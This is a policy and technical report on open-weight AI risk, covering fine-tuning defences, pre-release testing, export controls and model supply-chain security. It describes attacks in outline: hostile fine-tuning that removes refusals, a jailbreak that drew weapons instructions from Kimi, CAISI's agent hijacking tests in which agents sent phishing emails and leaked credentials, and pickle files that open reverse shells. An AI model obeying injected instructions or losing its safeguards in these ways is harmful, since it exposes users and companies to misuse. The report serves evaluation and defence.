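Some attackers don't need to fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), methods without fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. The defences had left the harmful knowledge in the weights and only made it harder to reach through fine-tuning. The paper proposes an extra form of training that made these attacks less successful but did not stop them, and it concludes that robust protection will have to eliminate the knowledge. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*,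 although neither paper offers a cheap way to remove what a model has already learned.

A compromise is to publish most of the model and protect the rest. In *Gradient Immunity* (2026), users can fine-tune most of the weights, but the provider freezes or encrypts a small part that is critical for safety. The tests exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. The scheme may therefore stop careless users and attackers with little money, but the tests don't show whether it would stop well-funded groups, which are the most able to run a frontier model.

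### Testing before release

Since most safeguards don't survive, a developer has to find out before publication what the model could do without them. The procedure has five steps:

1. Test the model at its worst. Give it good tools, remove its refusals, and fine-tune it for the dangerous task as a hostile expert would.
2. Compare the result with open-weight models that people can already download, and with closed models.
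3. Compare it with a limit set in advance, above which the developer will not publish the weights.
4. Release the model in stages, starting with access that the developer can still withdraw.
5. Warn the people whom the release could affect, and give them time to prepare.

OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss are the earliest well-documented case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers took the attacker's role and trained gpt-oss further, using OpenAI's own methods. This brought refusals close to zero without harming the model's general abilities.

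For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. They compared it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a "High" rating means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The hostile version of gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three. On outside tests it did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek's R1 with browsing.

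The testers trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges. It improved by less than the margin of error and stayed behind o3. Every model failed completely on the simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which more hacking practice did not fix.

OpenAI released the weights after an internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even the hostile versions had not reached "High", according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

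The comparison with rival open-weight models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for harm. The researchers also warn that their tests may understate what gpt-oss could do, because they had limited data and used fairly simple tools.

They also warn against relying on the comparison in step 2 alone. Step 3 is meant to prevent small increases from adding up to a dangerous model. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test, the best open-weight model scores 50, and each new release adds 3 (all invented figures). Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the fourth release scores 62.

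The limit should also be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If a provider's filters and bans stop nine in ten harmful uses, publishing the same model allows ten times as many to succeed. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open-weight models to set more conservative limits. They consider who might attack, the setting in which people will use the model, the abilities it adds and how well society could cope. A developer also has to allow for others improving the model. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 points, and hostile fine-tuning and better tools could each add 10, the model as published should score below 40.

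Few developers report testing a model against hostile fine-tuning before releasing its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular language-model families from 2025. Six mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, but only the documentation for gpt-oss described tests after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned training models to resist tampering or releasing them in stages. Developers may do more than they report, but an August 2026 version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still names gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have been tested this way before release.

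Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, but Moonshot had little time to act on the results. The framework by Tse and colleagues treats hostile fine-tuning as a necessary test before release. This is a change for Z.ai, which mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for when it released GLM-4.5 in 2025. The framework appeared more than two months after GLM-5.3's weights, so Z.ai's next large release will be a better test of whether the company follows it.

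### Releasing in stages

The simplest first stage is a hosted service, which lets the developer watch how people use the model, fix problems and cancel publication of the weights if it finds something alarming. The 11 days between Kimi K3's launch and the release of its weights, or the two weeks for GLM-5.3, are long enough to reveal obvious misuse, but careful attackers have good reason to wait for the weights.

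Casper and colleagues discuss several options between hosting a model and publishing it in full. A developer can give users most of the model and keep some layers on its own servers, but the two machines must then exchange data repeatedly for every answer, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, which is easy for small models. Another option ties the model to approved hardware, which smaller users may not be able to afford. A third encrypts the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has prepared, but this currently works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than any frontier model.

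If a model can find real vulnerabilities, it is useful to warn the affected organisations before publishing its weights. According to a news report of 17 November 2026 by Ding and Anderson, Z.ai carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. A warning gives maintainers time to fix known flaws, but it can't cover flaws that the model will find later, and two weeks' notice is too short for companies that take a month to install fixes.

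### Releases with reduced abilities

In late 2026 several Chinese developers tried to publish useful models with less hacking ability. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut back offensive functions in Hy4 before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba went further and announced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. The changes followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for certain kinds of attack.

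Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, said removing offensive hacking material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but not a perfect one.

How long the reduction lasts will depend on how each developer made it. A model never trained on hacking material might resist retraining for some time, as the biology models did. If the developer only skipped the final hacking exercises, an attacker would have much less to rebuild. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 shows how much such later training can add, and someone with enough money and data could try the same on Hy4. The gpt-oss tests are mildly reassuring because OpenAI's own experts gained little by giving the model extra hacking practice. However, they worked with a weaker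 model whose main problem was general clumsiness.

A lower score on hacking tests is therefore not enough to decide whether a reduced model is safe to publish. The useful figure is the cost of restoring the ability, which developers could estimate by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, and then publish. Defenders also need to know which useful abilities the reduced model has lost. Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot have reportedly improved their recent models' defensive abilities, but finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

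### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

The release of Kimi K3 turned these technical questions into a public dispute. Reports that American officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models alarmed much of the industry, and on 24 July 2026 a group of companies published Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories in its first days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). A later version lists about 270.

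The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies "are difficult to trace or reverse". They argue against prohibition because they think defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use. They add that closed models can also fail or be broken into, that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure", and that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms".

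Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post on the website of Anthropic. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. (Alignment concerns whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended.)

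Amodei agreed with the letter about competition and customer control. He rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He wrote, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." His main example was biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years.

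Both sides have commercial interests. The letter's signatories include Nvidia, which sells chips, and many companies that host open-weight models, while Anthropic sells closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI's position is unclear, because that article's title places it with Anthropic against open models, but OpenAI then signed the letter, which is dated two days after the article. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company that did not sign.

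The two sides disagree less about testing than about what to do when the evidence is incomplete. The letter also supports rigorous evaluation, but it asks for protections that respond to demonstrated harm. The developer of a closed model can wait for such evidence and then act, but copies of an open-weight model are already in circulation by the time the evidence arrives. The letter's signatories would answer that predictions of harm can be wrong, and that unnecessary restrictions also do damage.

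Tiered release would base the decision on a model's capability. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish more capable models only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be reduced. They note that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others, so a single rule for all open-weight models would make little sense. Amodei's exemption for less capable models follows similar reasoning. A tiered system would still need an agreed limit and a tester whom both sides trust, and in 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open-weight models would hand leadership in them to other countries.

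### Inspection by many

The letter compares open-weight models with open-source software, where outsiders can find and fix flaws that the original programmers missed. Brookings also says open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them.

Research on tampering supports part of this argument, because outsiders showed that the defences were weaker than their designers claimed. Some research on how models work internally also requires direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

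But a flaw in a model's weights is harder to fix than a flaw in open-source code. A programmer can correct the faulty line of code and send everyone an update. Weights have no such line to correct, and outsiders usually lack the data to retrain the model. If the developer releases a corrected version, companies that want a safer model will install it, but the old version will still work and criminals can keep using it.

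In 2026, the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 after a week of conversation with the model, which then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no answer. Outside testing had found the weakness, but Moonshot still had to respond, and a fix to its own service would not have changed the copies that other people were running.

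Having many people inspect a model's weights helps honest users choose models and helps developers build better ones, but it does little to stop deliberate misuse of a model that is already public. Developers could get some of the same benefit before publication by giving outside researchers temporary access to the weights, though fewer people would be looking.

### When others publish anyway

Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Withholding a model still gives defenders extra time until someone else publishes a comparable one. Withholding gpt-oss would have gained them little time, since similar open-weight models already existed. GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, so holding it back for longer would probably have gained them more.

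Restraint also becomes more valuable as more developers practise it. Suppose five developers could each publish a dangerous model within a year, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. The chance that none of them does is about 3%. If one developer commits to holding back, that chance rises to only 6%, but if four commit, it rises to 50%. These numbers are invented, and real developers' decisions aren't independent because they watch one another. Still, the example shows why one company's caution can have little effect even when caution by all of them would matter a great deal. Amodei accepts the same point about testing, which he says would have to be global and include China.

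The late-2026 releases suggest that developers can move in the same direction, at least for hacking. Government pressure may explain much of this, but it can't explain all of it, because Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 and sent out its warnings in August, about two months before the Chinese ministry published its draft.

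## Export controls and bans on models by country of origin

Governments can override a developer's decision about who may have a model. An export control requires people to get a licence before they send a listed item abroad, or forbids them to send it at all. A ban by country of origin stops a government's own agencies or companies from using foreign models. Five questions help to show what such a rule can achieve:

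- What does it cover? Weights, the chips that run them, online services and products built on a model are all different items.
- Whom does it bind? A rule for government agencies leaves private companies alone.
- Does it exempt published weights?
- Where can officials enforce it? They can inspect a data centre, but they can't easily find a file on a private computer.
- How can people avoid it?

### The American control on weights

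In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American export control on AI models, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the control covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). Anyone sending these weights abroad needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant for 18 close allies and partners of the United States and refuse for everywhere else.

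The control exempted published weights, because American export rules do not cover published technology. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If somebody published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, closed models trained with fewer would need no licence, even if they were above the original threshold. A foreign developer could therefore loosen the American control by publishing a large enough model.

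BIS (2025) also claimed authority over model weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips. Data-centre operators with special approval had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave them. But the conditions allowed these operators to offer models as an online service and expressly did not restrict intentional publication.

The control could have worked against undisclosed transfers, because few companies can afford such training and BIS knows who they are, but it could not have stopped a developer from publishing its model. A developer could also stay below the threshold and still benefit from better training methods.

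None of this was tested in practice. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials can still act against a single closed model. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the Commerce Department directed Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict access to Fable 5.

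### The remote-access rule

The regulation that removed the control on weights also tightened American controls on computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips but appeared free to rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS (2026) says the new rule should stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on shipping chips.

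Under a US rule, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies, or to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share their workloads count as one. The rule also binds foreign data-centre operators that start renting their chips to such customers later, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and suppliers must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers.

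By a rough calculation, the 750 chips allowed under the limit could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that. This is roughly an eighth of the computation used to train the largest Chinese models. The same chips have enough memory to hold about 40 copies of Kimi K3 at 4 bits per weight. The limit therefore restricts training a new frontier model much more than running a finished one.

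The rule does not cover weights, published or not. It may delay future Chinese models, but it does not restrict copies of existing ones. Chinese companies could try to avoid it by hiding who owns a customer, smuggling chips, renting from several unconnected data centres or using Chinese chips.

The new US rule on remote access to advanced AI chips may face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers. BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023. The new rule is already in force, but operators that were over the limit when it came out have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and BIS is accepting comments until 19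 January.

### China's Announcement 48

Two Chinese ministries issued Announcement 48 on 16 October 2026. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that China prohibits or restricts from export. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, explains that exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a large model if the model met any one of these thresholds:

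- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in public evaluations, whether for overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or something else.

Core technology includes weights, source code, the model's design, training methods and important checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. Three well-known models compare with the thresholds as follows:

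| Model | 10^26 operations | 2 trillion parameters | Global top ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | No | Yes, 2.8 trillion | Possibly, but its size is enough |
| GLM-5.3 | No | No, about 744 billion | Possibly, for example in a ranking of hacking ability |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | No | No | Possibly for usage, since a DeepSeek model was among OpenRouter's six most popular in July |

The "no" answers for operations are based on estimates by Epoch AI, which put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. A model can have trillions of parameters and still stay below the threshold, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per training token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, but its name indicates that only 95 billion are active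 for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the total would be 6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10^25 operations.

The parameter threshold therefore matters more for Chinese models today. Only four exceeded it when ChinaTalk wrote in October, but ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to exceed it too. A developer could also design a model to stay just below 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is the hardest to predict because the draft does not name a ranking body and rankings disagree. According to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, Chinese models took the top three places for usage on OpenRouter in October. If the ranking measured usage, a cheap and popular model could need a licence without being especially capable.

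Even so, the draft would not restrict the published weights of any model in the table. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) confirms that the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. The thresholds would apply to these models' successors and to code and checkpoints the developers have kept private.

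According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would also require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, and would ban the export of some tools for generating malicious code. A successor to GLM-5.3 might therefore need a licence because of its hacking ability, whatever its size.

Another entry covers models trained on what China calls "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) describes an exemption for models whose training data includes no more than 0.1% important data, if they also meet conditions on safety and use. For a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, 0.1% would still be 40 billion tokens. Outsiders could not check the share without seeing the training data.

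The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data and size as parts of a single test. On that reading, Kimi K3 would pass the threshold only if Moonshot had also trained it on important data. ChinaTalk and the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the two as separate entries.

The biggest uncertainty is how China would treat the first publication of a new model's weights, since the exemption may not apply to weights that are not yet public. The Commerce Ministry promises streamlined procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licences. Shivam cites an analyst, Alex Colville, who says it is unclear what this promise means in practice. If officials approve every application immediately, applicants are in effect only required to notify them, but if officials can delay or refuse applications, they can decide which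 Chinese models the rest of the world may download.

The draft treats online services more leniently. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model through a Chinese company's app or website. Installing the model on servers abroad would count as an export. A Chinese company that owned the servers might get an automatic licence, while a foreign cloud company might have to wait for an ordinary one. This could push foreign users from hosts in their own country to services run by Chinese companies, the arrangement that worries American officials most.

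The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. Akin noted in late November that the ministry had not released all the details of the easier licences. However, a temporary rule has required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. It covers sales of technology, licences for foreign use of model weights, and deals that put Chinese technology owners under foreign control. The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open publication, according to ChinaTalk.

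China can enforce these rules against companies and staff within its borders, and sometimes beyond them. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Officials have no similar control over files already on foreign computers. ChinaTalk points out that developers therefore have a reason to publish large models before the rules are final.

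### American limits on Chinese models

The American government has considered broad limits on Chinese models but has imposed only narrow ones. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would require Americans to get a government licence to access their technology. In July 2026, after the launch of Kimi K3, officials also discussed purchasing restrictions and security warnings. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) notes that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people can download the weights.

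The main rule in force is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order dated 24 July and published on 20 October 2026. It bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek products and requires them to remove any they already have. It also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Military and intelligence systems come under separate authorities, some of which had already acted. The Pentagon's information systems agency, for example, began blocking DeepSeek in January 2025 (NDTV Profit, *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*).

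DHS can enforce this order because it applies to the government's own purchases and computers. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and DHS will review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order does not exempt published weights, so an agency can't keep using DeepSeek by running the model on its own machines. But the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. In September, Reuters reported that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

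A model's country of origin can be hard to determine. The American company Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained on outputs from its own R1 model. Regulators writing an origin rule have to specify whether origin depends on the base model, the later training or the company selling the product. Without reliable records, a supplier may not know that the rule applies to it.

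Two wider proposals had not been adopted as of December. Officials were discussing whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. On 20 November the chairmen of two US House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Their investigation of Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash did not establish that the companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

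### What origin tells a buyer

The best-known evidence about the security of Chinese models comes from tests of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025 by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read, an attack known as agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details in a simulated environment.

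CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. For a company that adopts a model, hijacking is more worrying than jailbreaking, which mainly helps users who want to misuse the model, because an outsider can turn the company's own agent against it.

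These were large differences, but they don't show that Chinese origin caused them. DeepSeek may have spent less effort on training its models to resist attacks. The ratio of 12 also leaves out the underlying rates, and an increase from 1% to 12% would matter less than one from 5% to 60%. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so a company choosing a model in December 2026 needs tests of the version it plans to use. Those tests need to cover less obvious faults too. CrowdStrike, for example, found that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

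Origin is more informative about legal duties. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. DHS argues that Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to data on DeepSeek's servers, and that prompts from government staff could reveal useful intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. How far this matters to a buyer depends on who runs the model:

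| Arrangement | Where prompts go | What the buyer still has to worry about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own app or service | To DeepSeek's servers in China | Official demands for data, flaws in the app and weaknesses in the model |
| Published weights on an American host | To the host | The host's own security and weaknesses in the model |
| Published weights on the buyer's machines | Nowhere, unless other software or a connected tool sends them out | Weaknesses in the model and unsafe files in the download |

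Most of DHS's reasons concern the arrangement in the first row: data storage in China, collection of users' personal details and flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malicious software, but the research it cited was on the app. The case for banning downloaded weights is therefore weaker than the case for banning the service. A complete ban is easier for agencies to follow, though, and some may lack the staff to check a model or keep its agents isolated.

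### Chokepoints, free speech and lost markets

Supporters of export controls argue for acting at chokepoints, where a few companies control something that everyone else needs. The best example is advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. Running them in large numbers also takes buildings and a great deal of electricity. Closed models have a chokepoint too, because one developer controls access. Published weights have no chokepoint once thousands of people hold copies. Officials could still pressure large hosts and hubs, but this would not stop criminals from using private copies.

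Export controls at a chokepoint still have drawbacks. The remote-access rule makes foreign data centres investigate their customers, and companies in affected countries may prefer chips from a supplier that doesn't require these checks. The controls also work slowly, since a Chinese developer can keep improving an existing model with the computing power it already has.

Licensing can also be challenged on free speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about American export rules for encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If it also protects weights, requiring researchers to get a licence before publishing them would be a prior restraint, a form of censorship that American courts rarely allow. Opponents can reply that programmers exchange ideas through source code, whereas nobody can read a file of weights, and people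 publish weights mainly so that others can run the model. Researchers do study weights, however, so they have some scientific content. The *Junger* court also accepted that the government may regulate what code does. The January 2025 rule avoided most of this argument by exempting published weights.

Bans on foreign models also raise a question about the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. Yet in January 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, largely because of the data the app collected about Americans. That reasoning applies fairly well to a Chinese chatbot service but poorly to downloaded weights, because a model on an American company's own computers need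 not send anything to China. Rules for federal purchases are easier to defend in court, since the government may choose what it buys.

The third dispute is about markets. Critics quoted by Uko say a ban would stifle innovation and encourage monopolies. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites Chinese experts who say restrictions would expose American weaknesses without stopping China's progress. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but the two American committee chairmen partly agree about the weaknesses, having found that the United States lacks open-weight models that match Chinese ones on price and performance. If so, a ban now would raise costs for American companies while their foreign competitors kept using the cheaper models. Limits on exporting American models carry a similar risk, because customers who can't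 get them can download Chinese ones.

Supporters of restrictions answer that cheap models create dependence, which Beijing could later exploit. China's draft gives this worry some support, because a Chinese official may be able to decide whether an American company that has built a product on Kimi K3 gets the weights of the next version. The company can keep the copy it has, and nobody in China can disable it. The risk is therefore a good reason for the company to make sure it can switch models, but a much weaker reason to delete a copy that already works.

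## Choosing a source for a model and checking its files

A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has to establish that the files came from the publisher it chose and that loading them is safe. Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example decides to host its 27-billion-parameter coding assistant itself. It could check the model in this order:

1. Confirm the publisher, for example by following a link from the developer's own website.
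2. Fix the exact version to download.
3. Compare each file's hash, a kind of fingerprint, with the one the publisher lists.
4. Verify the publisher's signature, if there is one.
5. Choose a format that holds only data.
6. Scan the files for malicious code.
7. Load the model on an isolated machine without network access.
8. Compare the configuration files and the chat template, which arranges each conversation for the model, with the developer's originals.

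### Publisher and version

Attackers give their uploads the names of well-known models. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a repository that appeared on Hugging Face in March 2026 and claimed to hold a Qwen2 model. The weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. The repository had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it. A fake MiniLM model had 126 downloads within an hour of its upload, so a download count is poor evidence that anyone has examined a model.

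A correct name can also lead to the wrong publisher. In 2025 Unit 42 showed that when somebody deletes a Hugging Face account, another person can register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. Programs that load the model by name then fetch the replacement. Unit 42 demonstrated this on Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, which still offered models from deleted accounts.

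Fixing the version protects against this. Hugging Face gives every saved state of a repository an identifier calculated from its contents. If the insurer's software requests the version with a specific identifier, a newcomer's repository won't contain it and the download will fail. This also stops the original publisher from changing the model without the insurer noticing. But the insurer misses corrections until somebody chooses a newer version and repeats the checks.

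### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the insurer's copy matches the one the publisher lists, the insurer has exactly the file that the publisher listed.

This comparison is only as reliable as the source of the publisher's hash. Someone who takes over the publisher's account can replace both the file and the hash shown beside it. A hash from the developer's website is better evidence, because the attacker would also have to break into that site. The intruders who entered Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026 did not alter any public models, as far as the company could tell, but a hub's customers shouldn't have to rely on that. The insurer should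 also record the hash of the copy it tests, so it can later confirm that its servers are running the same copy.

A signature links a file to a publisher. The publisher lists the model's files and their hashes, then signs the list with a private key that only the publisher holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The list should include the configuration, the tokenizer and any scripts as well as the weights, since an attacker could change any file left off the list without invalidating the signature. A person who re-registers a deleted account can copy its name but can't sign with the old key.

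A valid signature proves who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't prove that the model behaves well, because a careless or dishonest publisher can sign a bad model. When the volunteer in the insurer's example compressed the model to 4 bits, every weight file changed, so the developer's signature no longer applied. The volunteer could sign the new copy, but that would prove only that it came from the volunteer. To connect it to the original, the volunteer would also need to sign a statement identifying the original file and describing the conversion, and the insurer would have to trust that statement or repeat the conversion.

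Publishers have the tools to sign their models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a free program for signing models in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue that year. Signing is rare elsewhere. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people redistribute compressed GGUF files without signatures or any record of how they were made.

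People who use a model rarely seem to check its source or its files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examined 1,156 Python files that used models flagged by a security database. The files came from 817 software projects, and none of the recurring patterns in their code included a step to verify where a model came from or make it safer before loading it. These results probably overstate the problem, because careful developers are less likely to use a flagged model, and some companies check a model by hand before anyone writes code for it.

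### Formats that can run code

Some model files are partly programs. Python's pickle format stores a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out when it loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the risky instructions into those that fetch a function from an installed library, those that call it, and those that alter existing objects. A harmless file uses these instructions to rebuild the layers of a network, but an attacker can use them to fetch and call a function that runs operating-system commands. The attacker's code then has the same access to the machine as the person who loaded the model.

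Hugging Face created the safetensors format to avoid this. A safetensors file contains arrays of numbers with their names and dimensions, and no executable code. GGUF also restricts what a file can contain, although it bundles a chat template with the weights.

Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%). Nvidia, IBM and OpenAI had published some of these repositories, and OpenAI's most popular model with pickle-based files had 7.2 million downloads a month. Developers know about the danger. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) sorted 753 posts from security discussions on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that unsafe file loading was among the most frequent problems.

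A company that has to use a pickle file can open it with a restricted loader, which allows only functions from an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes such a loader. But harmless models sometimes need functions outside the list. PickleBall, a research tool that makes a separate list for each software library, blocked all 84 malicious files in one test collection but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

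A data-only format doesn't help if the repository also supplies a program. Some models have an unusual design that the standard software can't build, so their publishers include Python code for it. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the user has to allow this code by setting "trust_remote_code". Developers in the study of flagged models often set it in the same line that loaded the model. It is safer to leave the option off. If the model won't work without it, somebody should read the code and pin it to the version they read, because the publisher could later change the code without changing the weights.

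### Malicious files and scanner errors

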